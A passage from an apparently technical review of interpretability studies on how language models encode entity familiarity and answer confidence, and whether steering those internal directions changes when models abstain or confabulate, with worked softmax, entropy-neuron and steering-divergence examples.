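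Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in the base model but steered the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it cannot answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown latent made the model refuse almost every question, for all four entity types. Adding the known latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without steering.

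They compared these results with the average effect of 10 random latents at the same layer and strength. This controls for the length of the added vector, which was about twice that of the residual stream vector and so may have produced off-distribution activations. They also built an "orthogonalised" model by altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream to stop it writing along the unknown direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model's ordinary refusals depend on something along that direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and adding the known latent did not reduce refusals in Llama.

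### Later studies of the same mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) traced how features like these influence one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while features for known entities and known answers suppress them. The model apologises and declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, but it named a seemingly random sport when the researchers activated the known-answer features.

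This agrees with the Gemma results, except that activating the "unknown names" features did not make Claude refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions much stronger than the features' ordinary activation, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B latents. The latents still distinguished known from unknown entities on a held-out set, with AUROCs of 87 and 75. Steering with the unknown latent raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. But when Che and Li set that latent at the name to a high value from its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The latent can therefore control abstention when steered strongly while contributing little to it in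 ordinary use.

Because a single latent may be too narrow to carry the whole familiarity signal, Che and Li also computed a broader direction, the difference in mean activations between known and unknown entities. They paired questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones, then set each known-entity question's value along this direction to that of its unknown-entity partner. This reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention in Llama but only 27% in Gemma, where the unknown latent alone had reproduced 12%.

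Some models hardly use familiarity to decide whether to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 784 factual questions. The model refused 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default, whereas Gemma and Claude abstain by default.

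Even a clear familiarity signal may have no effect on the output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction at a late layer that separated invented from real entities, with a gap 6.9 times the average for random directions. It directly made refusal words less likely. Deleting the direction left the model's prediction for "Norlandia", an invented country, essentially unchanged. This deletion tests only the direct path from that layer to the output, so familiarity could still have influenced the answer earlier.

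### Steering may remove the knowledge itself

The unknown latent also affects how the model retrieves facts. In a transformer, attention heads move information from one token position to another. Ferrando and colleagues identified heads that carry facts from a name to the position where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these facts include "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". The heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown latent at a name reduces their attention to that name, even when it is famous.

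Suppose a researcher adds the unknown latent and asks which team Kawhi Leonard plays for. If this stops the heads from retrieving "Clippers", the model has no evidence for any team and declines to answer. That refusal would be appropriate, because the intervention has made the answer unavailable. This is a serious confound because the experiment would then show that the model abstains when it lacks the answer, but not that it uses the latent to determine whether it has the answer.

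This could probably explain less of the published effect for unknown entities than for famous ones. The 100 test questions for Gemma were about entities for which the model had got every attribute wrong, so it had little knowledge to lose. Weaker attention might still have removed the loose associations it would otherwise have used to guess. For a famous player, induced ignorance is a much more plausible explanation.

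Much of the effect seems to require steering after the name. When Che and Li raised the unknown latent to its steered level at the name alone, abstention rose by 12 points. When they applied the original form of steering, which continues to the end of the prompt, it rose by 46 points, though the two experiments used different questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that the latent reduces attention by changing what the heads read at the name, but steering after the name cannot change what the name's own position contains. It could still change what later positions attend to, so these results do not rule out reduced retrieval.

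The results for Gemma 2 9B also suggest that steering can increase refusals without suppressing attention. Ferrando and colleagues compared the top unknown latent with 10 random latents on 100 prompts. The unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than 9 of the random latents did in Gemma 2 2B, all 10 in Llama, and only one in Gemma 2 9B, though it still increased refusals there. However, the attention tests used a coefficient of 100, while the refusal experiments used 400 to 550, so the stronger steering may have suppressed attention in Gemma 2 9B too.

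Kazei's experiment on Qwen avoids most of this problem by intervening late. He added a refusal direction once, at the last token of the prompt and after the last layer. By then the model had finished all its retrieval for the first word of its reply and only had to convert the result into output probabilities. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered correctly, adding the direction at 0.9 times the length of the activation vector made 63% of replies open with refusal wording, but 57% of replies still gave the right answer. At twice that strength, every reply opened with refusal wording and 53% were still right. Adding a direction can therefore start a refusal without removing the fact. But Kazei's direction mainly selects an opening phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", so this result does not show what a familiarity direction does.

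A direct test would add the unknown latent while the model processes questions about well-known entities, and require an answer to each. If accuracy falls, the latent has damaged retrieval. Researchers could also add the latent while holding the retrieval heads' attention at its unsteered values. If refusals still increased, reduced attention by those heads could not explain that increase.

### Popular names and confident mistakes

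Familiarity could also raise confidence in wrong answers. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions about films, songs and basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it, and the association between two entities by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

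When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. For example, a model may name a better-known director when asked who directed a little-known film.

Ni and colleagues then calculated how confidence in wrong answers varied with each kind of popularity while holding the others constant. For films and songs, confidence had a correlation of 0.14 to 0.66 with question–answer association, but only −0.01 to 0.11 with the popularity of the entity in the question. For basketball players' birthplaces, confidence had almost no relation to association and a correlation of about 0.16 with the player's popularity. The link between association and confidence did not weaken in larger Qwen2.5 models.

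These are correlations, so they don't prove that popularity causes overconfidence. But they give a reason to expect that a confidence direction encodes more than the familiarity of the name in the question. It may also encode how often the question's entity and the proposed answer appear together in text. Matching trials only on the fame of the person asked about would not control for this co-occurrence.

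### Whether familiarity concerns the model or the name

The best argument for treating familiarity as self-directed is that it depends on what a particular model has learned. Ferrando and colleagues labelled entities by whether Gemma could answer questions about them, and a model trained on different text would have different known entities. An observer who read only the question could not be sure whether a name was labelled known or unknown. The researchers wrote that their finding "suggests that models might have self-knowledge". The conference abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* says more strongly that it "shows that models can have self-knowledge".

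Another experiment in the same work shows that the latents influence what Gemma reports about its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given entity. Adding the unknown latent moved its answer towards "no", and adding the known latent moved it slightly towards "yes". This seems to support the view above, but the latents could have this effect while representing only the name, because anyone asked whether they know a name can answer by checking whether it sounds familiar.

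Dependence on training is also too weak a criterion, because a familiarity feature can be specific to one model without being about that model, just like a firmly stored fact about Bernoulli. The feature might represent only that a name occurred often, or that many facts are associated with it.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a related alternative, that the latents merely track how predictable each token is. Across ordinary text, the correlations between activation and predictability were at most 0.067 in size, which they considered negligible. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a latent that is rarely active cannot correlate strongly with something that varies at every token. The known latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as simply on or off, then

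difference in predictability ≈ 0.067 / √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.87 standard deviations

so tokens on which it is active may be considerably more predictable than others. The unknown latent's correlation was zero, so predictability is a poor explanation for that one. In any case, the predictability of a token in context is not the frequency of a name in training, which this test did not measure.

Word order is also a problem for the self-directed reading. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions, so in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activations at the title cannot depend on whether the question will be about the director or the running time. A latent read there can indicate at most that the model knows some things about the film. Ferrando and colleagues gave each entity a single label for all its attributes, so their selection favoured latents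 that are general in this way.

Whether a model recognizes a name is a poor guide to whether a particular answer about it will be right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Linear probes separated the famous names from the obscure real ones almost perfectly at every model size, so odd spellings in the invented names cannot explain the signal. Yet the number of famous athletes that the models identified correctly in all five attempts rose from 0 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33. Among the famous athletes, no measure reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. The models refused to answer only twice in 2,520 attempts.

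Recognition can also be mistaken. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names. For real public figures that it recognised, Gemini gave the right age 99% of the time but the right country of residence only 88%.

On this evidence, familiarity is best classed as a first-order feature of the entity, though it depends on the model's training. It correlates with the model's ability to answer because models tend to have learned more about entities whose names appear often in their training data.

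### The famous person and the obscure fact

The two readings differ most clearly when familiarity with the entity doesn't match ability to answer the question. One example is a question about a famous person's obscure attribute, such as the birthplace of Michael Jordan's great-grandmother. Another is a question about an unknown person when the prompt supplies the answer: "Wilson Brown was born in Dayton. Where was Wilson Brown born?"

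The table assumes that the model uses the signal in deciding whether to abstain, and that the researcher keeps it within its natural range.

| Case | If the signal represents a familiar name | If the signal estimates ability to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Famous person, obscure fact, unsteered | Signal high; model tends to guess | Signal low; model tends to abstain |
| Same, signal raised | Little change | More guesses |
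| Same, signal lowered | More abstention | Little change |
| Unknown person, fact in prompt, unsteered | Signal low; model tends to abstain | Signal high; model tends to answer |
| Same, signal raised | More correct answers | Little change |
| Same, signal lowered | Little change | More abstention |

The Wilson Brown case also helps address induced ignorance, because the model can copy "Dayton" from the prompt instead of recalling it from the name. If the model refuses when steered strongly towards "unknown" but still gives the right answer when it has to choose one, loss of knowledge cannot explain the refusal. For the obscure fact about Jordan, the model has no stored answer to lose.

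Lindsey and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. The model declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused. The familiar-name reading predicts both the unsteered answer and the effect of lowering the signal.

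This is only one example, however, and the features were less active than for the question about Jordan's sport. The lower activity could reflect a lower estimate of the chance of answering correctly (the self-directed reading) or Karpathy's being less famous than Jordan (the familiar-name reading). A better comparison would ask about a well-known and an obscure attribute of the same person, mentioning the attribute before the name so that activations at the name could reflect it.

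None of these studies steered familiarity in the second case, with the answer in the prompt. Che and Li ran a related experiment in which the question and answer stayed the same but the name changed. They asked about a video game as "Battlefield Play4Free" and as "BFP4F", and did the same for 500 pairs of common and rare names. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying all the activations at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. So at natural strength, the known latent does not let the model retrieve facts that it fails to retrieve from a rare name.

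Using pairs of questions about the same person would also improve the confidence direction. If every high-confidence trial has a low-confidence partner about the same entity, the entity's general familiarity largely cancels in the subtraction. The resulting direction can still include the association between the entity and a particular answer, so the researcher would have to match that separately.

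## Output entropy, answer evidence and the tendency to abstain

Steering along a confidence direction that carries no information about difficulty or familiarity could still change abstention at the last step, where the model turns its activations into probabilities for the answer tokens. Steering may lower the probability of the chosen answer by flattening the whole distribution, weakening the evidence for that answer, or raising the score of the abstain option. Log-probability confidence drops in all three cases, so the drop alone does not show which change occurred.

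### One symptom, three causes

The model's final scores are called logits. Each token has one, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a question has four real options with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, and an abstain option with logit 1.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 1 and 4.48, which sum to 16.59. The top answer has a probability of 7.39/16.59, or 0.45, and abstention has 0.27. If an intervention only adds 1 to the abstain logit, the sum rises to 24.29, the top answer's probability falls to 0.30 and the probability of abstention rises to 0.50.

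Confidence seems to have moved from the answer to the abstain option, but the scores of the four answers are exactly what they were. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one of them lowers all the others. Renormalising over the real options exposes this:

share of option i = p_i / (1 − p_abstain) = exp(z_i) / Σ_real exp(z_j)

The abstain logit cancels out of the formula. The top answer's share is 0.61 before the push and 0.61 after it.

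The table compares this push with weaker evidence and with a flatter distribution. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over all five options.

| Change to the logits | Top answer | Abstain | Share among real options | Entropy | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 1.35 | Top answer |
| Add 1 to the abstain logit | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.22 | Abstain |
| Lower the top answer's logit by 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 1.44 | Abstain |
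| Divide all logits by 2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.53 | Top answer |

All three changes lower the top answer's probability to about 0.3. The push on the abstain option also lowers entropy because it concentrates probability on abstaining, even though the model looks less confident in its answer.

The share can identify a change to the abstain option's logit, but it cannot separate weaker evidence from flattening. The gaps between logits can, and a researcher can recover them from the output probabilities using z_i − z_j = log(p_i/p_j). Flattening the distribution by dividing every logit by 2 halves every gap. Weakening the evidence by lowering the top logit by 0.6 shrinks the gap between the best two answers from 1 to 0.4 but leaves the gap between the second and third at 1.

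Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. Unlike the other changes, flattening alone cannot make a greedily decoded model start abstaining. If z_i is greater than z_j, then z_i/T is greater than z_j/T for any positive T, so dividing all logits by T leaves the most probable token unchanged, however low its probability gets. If the model samples at random from its distribution, flattening can raise or lower the abstention rate. With five options, one of which is to abstain, extreme flattening gives each a probability of 0.20, so it raises a chance of abstaining that was below 0.20 and lowers one that was above it.

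Calibration that divides all logits by a single constant preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change the order of confidence values between questions with more than two options. Kumaran and colleagues state incorrectly that it preserves the order of confidence values in general. For example, logits of 3, 2.5, −2 and −2 give a top probability of 0.62, and logits of 1.7, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.65. After division by 5, the top probabilities are 0.38 and 0.32, so the order is reversed. Which trials count as high-confidence and go into a steering vector therefore depends partly on the calibration constant, which was 5.1 for Gemma 3.

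Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the Gemma 3 steering effect to a redistribution of confidence. They measure redistribution as the change in the probability of the highest real option minus the change in the probability of abstaining, using probabilities that include the abstain option. In the softmax example, this measure is −0.14 − 0.23 = −0.37, which would count as a large redistribution even though only one token's score changed.

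They did renormalise in a separate analysis without steering, which compared the model's distribution over the four real options before and after the abstain option became available. In Gemma 3, the real option that led before still led the other three afterwards in 77.5% of the trials the model answered and 66.9% of those on which it abstained. Abstention is therefore associated with some reordering of the real options, which a higher score for "5" alone would not produce. The difference could arise because the options were closer to begin with on the abstained trials, which would make the leading option more likely to change. Applying the same renormalisation to the steered trials would show how much of the redistribution remains.

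A constant share would not prove that the model fails to monitor itself. If self-monitoring marked an answer as unreliable, it might only raise the abstain score and leave the evidence for each answer unchanged. The check prevents us from wrongly inferring lower confidence in an answer from its lower probability, but it doesn't show what raised the abstain score. Changing the abstain option's label would help identify the cause. Abstaining was always option 5 in the Gemma 3 experiment, and if steering acted on the token "5" itself, moving the abstain option to position 2 would break the effect.

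The tendency to abstain can change while the evidence stays fixed. In Kumaran's two-stage experiment, models answered and rated their confidence before they saw the prompt that let them abstain. Deleting a cautionary passage from that prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions from 72% to 35%, and Gemma 4's from 15% to 3%. The answers and confidence ratings were the same under both prompts.

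### Neurons that change only the spread

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains a known mechanism for flattening, in which a small group of "entropy neurons" regulates the spread of a model's output. A neuron here is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. Entropy neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, yet they hardly affect any token's logit directly.

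The explanation lies in the two steps after the last layer, where LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size and the unembedding matrix then converts it into logits. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions in the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them. The response is close to zero from about the 755th direction onwards, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions.

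Suppose the part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix reads has length L, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length a at right angles to it. LayerNorm divides everything by the total length, so, leaving aside some small learned constants, every logit is multiplied by

L / √(L² + a²)

If a equals L, the factor is 0.71. In the example above, the probability of the top answer would fall from 0.45 to 0.37, the probability of abstention would fall only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26, and the order of the options would stay the same.

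To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement while holding LayerNorm's scale constant. This removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but hardly changed the results for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

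The neurons seem to serve as a hedge against confident errors. When GPT-2 reads a 100-token passage a second time, it can predict each next token with high confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Capping that neuron at its average activation from the first reading reduced output entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

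Stolfo and colleagues also described "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons can change how the options rank. In a multiple-choice test, they might raise the logit of whichever option number is most common in ordinary text, which would be a first-order influence on abstention unrelated to the question.

Later work has supported the LayerNorm mechanism and shown some of its limits. In GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that ablating the three strongest of these neurons lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identified sparse-autoencoder latents that alter entropy through RMSNorm, a simpler variant of LayerNorm.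 Some shifted entropy far more than a random baseline did, but others in the same leftover space had almost no effect, so a latent's location alone does not establish its function.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence between the two. This conclusion is a little too strong, since earlier layers might activate the same neurons differently after training, but the finding gives no support to the idea that models learn to abstain by acquiring new entropy neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined a different role for entropy neurons, in conflicts between a fact in the prompt and a fact learned in training. It counted how often models switched from one source to the other after ablation.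 Under greedy decoding, a model can switch at a given token only if the order of the logits changes, and uniform rescaling does not change that order.

Output entropy is a weak alternative explanation for confidence steering when decoding is greedy. A vector that worked only by changing the final scale would change log-probability confidence but have almost no effect on the abstention rate, so it could not explain the large swing in Gemma 3's abstention rate. A vector added at a middle layer is less constrained because later layers can use directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. A component that would leave the order of the options unchanged if added at the end might therefore change it when added earlier.

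### Verbal confidence and the decision to commit

Flattening is mostly dealt with, but separating answer evidence from the tendency to abstain is harder. Kumaran's two-stage experiment addresses this by testing which of the two each measure of confidence follows. At the second stage, the model replies A to commit to its answer or B to abstain. Kumaran tested four models, without step-by-step reasoning, on four-option factual questions and ten-option science and engineering problems.

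The table gives AUROC values for the factual questions. "Remainder" is what is left of verbal confidence after a linear regression has removed the part that log-probability confidence predicts:

remainder = verbal − (a + b × log-probability confidence)

| Model | Verbal: decision | Verbal: correctness | Log-prob.: decision | Log-prob.: correctness | Remainder: decision | Remainder: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
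| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

In Gemma 4, verbal confidence predicts well whether the model will answer or abstain, but it barely predicts whether the answer is correct. Log-probability confidence predicts both about equally well in that model, but in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o it also predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness, by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. This matters because Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 along a direction derived from output probabilities.

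Across both sets of questions, after Kumaran removed log-probability confidence from verbal confidence, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. After the reverse subtraction, the remainder predicted the decision at 0.63 and correctness at 0.69. In a regression that included all the measures, log-probability confidence accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, and the verbal measures typically added about 2%.

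Confidence still predicted the decision whether to abstain better than it predicted correctness when the abstention prompt contained no warning. The same gap appeared in models that reason before answering. Across four such models and four tests, verbal confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16. Log-probability confidence is a worse measure in these models because they have usually settled on an answer before giving it, so its probability is close to 1.

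### What the remainder can and cannot separate

Kumaran uses the remainder to choose between two accounts of verbal confidence. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right. In the second, it is the sum of that evidence and an independent component unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when verbal confidence falls below a threshold. Kumaran argues that under the first account the remainder should be pure noise and predict neither abstention nor correctness. Under the second, it should predict abstention but not correctness, which matches the data.

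The argument does not work if the model applies its threshold to the noisy reading, because the noise then helps to determine the decision. Let the evidence e and the noise n be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let the model commit when e + n is above zero. A perfect subtraction of e leaves n. The correlation ρ between n and e + n is 0.71, and for a threshold at the midpoint

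AUROC for the decision = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(ρ/√2) = 0.83

while the AUROC for correctness is 0.50. The noisy reading thus yields the pattern that was supposed to rule it out. As Kumaran has written them, the two accounts differ only in what they call the independent term.

The finding is still informative. The rating and the decision came from separate prompts, and these four models ran without random sampling, so whatever the rating and decision share must be a repeatable feature of how the model treats that question and answer. But that feature may be a repeatable mistake. A model that estimates its own correctness badly, for example by always overrating answers that sound familiar, will rate those answers highly and then commit to them. Its error will then predict commitment without predicting correctness.

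Kumaran's further evidence is that the remainder sometimes pointed the wrong way. In four of the eight combinations its AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with a higher remainder were less often right. Noise alone would not do that, but a first-order feature shared by both measures could. Suppose, with e and f independent and of equal variance, that

log-probability confidence = e + f

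verbal confidence = 0.2e + f

where e is the evidence for the answer and f is how familiar the answer seems. The regression slope is 0.6, and the remainder is −0.4e + 0.4f. It rises with familiarity and falls as the evidence grows. If the model commits when verbal confidence is high, the remainder will predict commitment and reverse for correctness, though verbal confidence itself is weakly related to being right. Kumaran's control for question difficulty is no substitute for a measure of how familiar the proposed answer is.

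### A decision readable in advance

Kumaran then looked for the same division in the model's activations. For Gemma 4, these came from the token immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. A linear probe at layer 38 predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66. The three behavioural measures of confidence together predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained more information about the decision than the model's ratings and output probabilities. The two probes gave similar figures for Gemma 3, 0.95 and 0.64.

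The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the last token of the question, before the options and the answer. This is evidence against a signal derived from the question alone, but not against features of the answer, such as how often it appears in text alongside the entity in the question, because these become available only after the model processes the answer.

The comparison between 0.94 and 0.66 is also uneven. The model computes whether to abstain from the question and the answer, so a good enough probe could in principle predict that decision perfectly. Correctness depends on the world, and no probe can recover from the activations a fact the model never learned in training. We should therefore expect a large difference between the two scores in almost any model whose reasons for abstaining are only weakly related to whether its answers are correct.

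Kumaran makes a stronger claim about the form of the signal, describing it as a nearly categorical commit-or-abstain signal. When projected onto the decision probe's direction, the trials fell into two clusters about three standard deviations apart, and the smaller one held 15.7% of them, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. This interpretation calls for caution because the methods section does not mention holding trials out for this projection, and a probe with thousands of inputs can easily separate 2,000 training trials. The activations also precede the abstention prompt, so they are identical whichever prompt follows. Under the prompt without a warning, Gemma 4 abstained on only 3.3% of the questions, so most of the trials in the smaller cluster must have ended in commitment, which is hard to reconcile with a decision already made. A graded signal with a threshold that shifts with the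 prompt fits the results under both prompts better.

The probe directions for decision and correctness were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation between stated confidence and accuracy, with a cosine below 0.04. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always have cosines close to zero, so these figures show only that the directions are not aligned. A procedure in the same paper uses the separation to improve calibration four- to sevenfold. It reads an accuracy estimate from the activations and steers the stated confidence to match. If steering can set stated confidence to a chosen value, a change in stated confidence is poor evidence that the model's estimate of its accuracy has changed.

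### Steering along what log-probability confidence leaves out

To find out whether the verbal signal affects the decision, Kumaran built two vectors for Gemma 4 from activations after the answer. Both came from the usual subtraction of averages, with 100 trials in each group, but one ranked trials by verbal confidence and the other by log-probability confidence. The vectors had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. Kumaran then removed the overlap:

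v_verbal,orth = v_verbal − (v_verbal · u) u

where u is the unit vector along the log-probability direction. Between 77% and 88% of the verbal vector's squared length remained. In Gemma 3 the cosine was about 0.80 at the layer where the decision was easiest to read, so only about a third would have remained, and Kumaran did not attempt the experiment there.

Steering took place at the last token of the abstention prompt, on 200 questions not used to build the vectors. Steering towards low verbal confidence raised the abstention rate. Steering towards high verbal confidence lowered it by a smaller amount, plausibly because Gemma 4 seldom abstained without steering. Steering with the log-probability vector, after the verbal direction was removed from it, also changed the abstention rate.

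This excludes one simple explanation, that the verbal vector works only because it contains a piece of the log-probability vector, but it leaves several others. Activations along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. If their correlation across trials is 0.6, either one predicts 36% of the variation in the other. Log-probability confidence may also depend on the activations in a non-linear way, or along directions that a difference between two averages misses. Later layers can also combine vectors that are perpendicular at layer 35. A direct check would be to steer along the verbal component and measure log-probability confidence among the real answers. If that confidence also changed, the subtraction would have failed to isolate anything specific to verbal confidence.

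The baselines limit the result further, because Kumaran compared steering with no steering, with the opposite sign and with the log-probability component, but not with random directions. The steering strength was 12% of the residual stream's length, twice the strongest used in the earlier Gemma 3 experiment, and Kumaran chose it as the smallest that reliably changed behaviour. The two signs had opposite effects, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation, because damage should shift abstention the same way whichever sign is used. This does not rule out an incidental effect on the output, since any vector that happens to raise the probability of one output relative to another will lower it when the sign is reversed.

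A always meant commit and B always meant abstain. Kumaran's vectors came from prompts with numbered options and no abstain option, so nothing in their construction favours B. On this point the design is better than that of the Gemma 3 experiment, whose vector came from prompts that included the abstain option. Kumaran's vectors could still favour one letter by accident, and running them with the letters swapped would detect this.

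Random-direction controls are especially important when measuring verbal confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct along an ambiguity direction, a sentiment direction and 20 random directions. The sentiment direction had little effect. The ambiguity direction beat most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently across tests or ways of eliciting confidence. Any effects of steering were mainly on stated confidence. The study measured calibration rather than abstention, so its result does not carry over directly to Gemma 4.

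If the missing controls all came out in Kumaran's favour, the vector would carry something specific to verbal confidence that influences the decision. Kumaran calls this commit-readiness. Steering it would show that the model acts on a disposition to act, which is close to a truism, but not that it uses an estimate of being right. If the model learned before answering that errors would be very harmful, its readiness to commit should fall, but its estimate of being right should not change. Reading the activations after the answer under high and low stakes, with the same questions and answers, would therefore show whether the verbal component follows readiness to commit or the estimate of being right.

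## Activations the model would not produce by itself

Steering can also put the model into a state it never reaches by itself, and its later layers' response may then be poor evidence of how it normally decides.

### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Suppose x and y are two features of the residual stream, where x is the model's confidence and y is how strongly it has retrieved an answer. Across ordinary trials, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. On one trial, both are −1.5. The experimenter adds 3 to x, which moves the state from (−1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, −1.5).

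About 7% of ordinary trials have an x above 1.5, and about 7% have a y below −1.5, so neither value is unusual by itself. But the difference x − y, which has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.32 in ordinary trials, is now 3. That is more than nine standard deviations from its mean, so practically no ordinary trial combines the two values this way.

A vector built by subtracting averages would do better here, because high-confidence trials also have stronger retrieval, so the vector would raise y along with x. Vectors that isolate one feature are riskier, such as the verbal-confidence vector that Kumaran steered in Gemma 4, whose overlap with the log-probability direction had been removed. If verbal confidence and log-probability usually rise together, raising verbal confidence alone produces the mismatch in the sketch.

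Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can reproduce a steered state. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the states they produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and almost any change to a state, however small, gives one that no prompt produces. For a confidence experiment, this matters less than whether the later layers process the steered state much as they would the natural states near it.

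### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how much activations diverge from natural ones under three common interventions: adding a difference between averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values along learned directions. In all three cases, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed among themselves.

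Some divergence from natural activations is harmless. If the next step multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the addition changes nothing downstream. Divergence is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. The network may then give the expected answer through a computation it does not normally use.

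One of their synthetic examples shows how this happens with a difference between averages. A small network receives four numbers and passes them to three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. There are two natural A states and two natural B states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds v to each B state.

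| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

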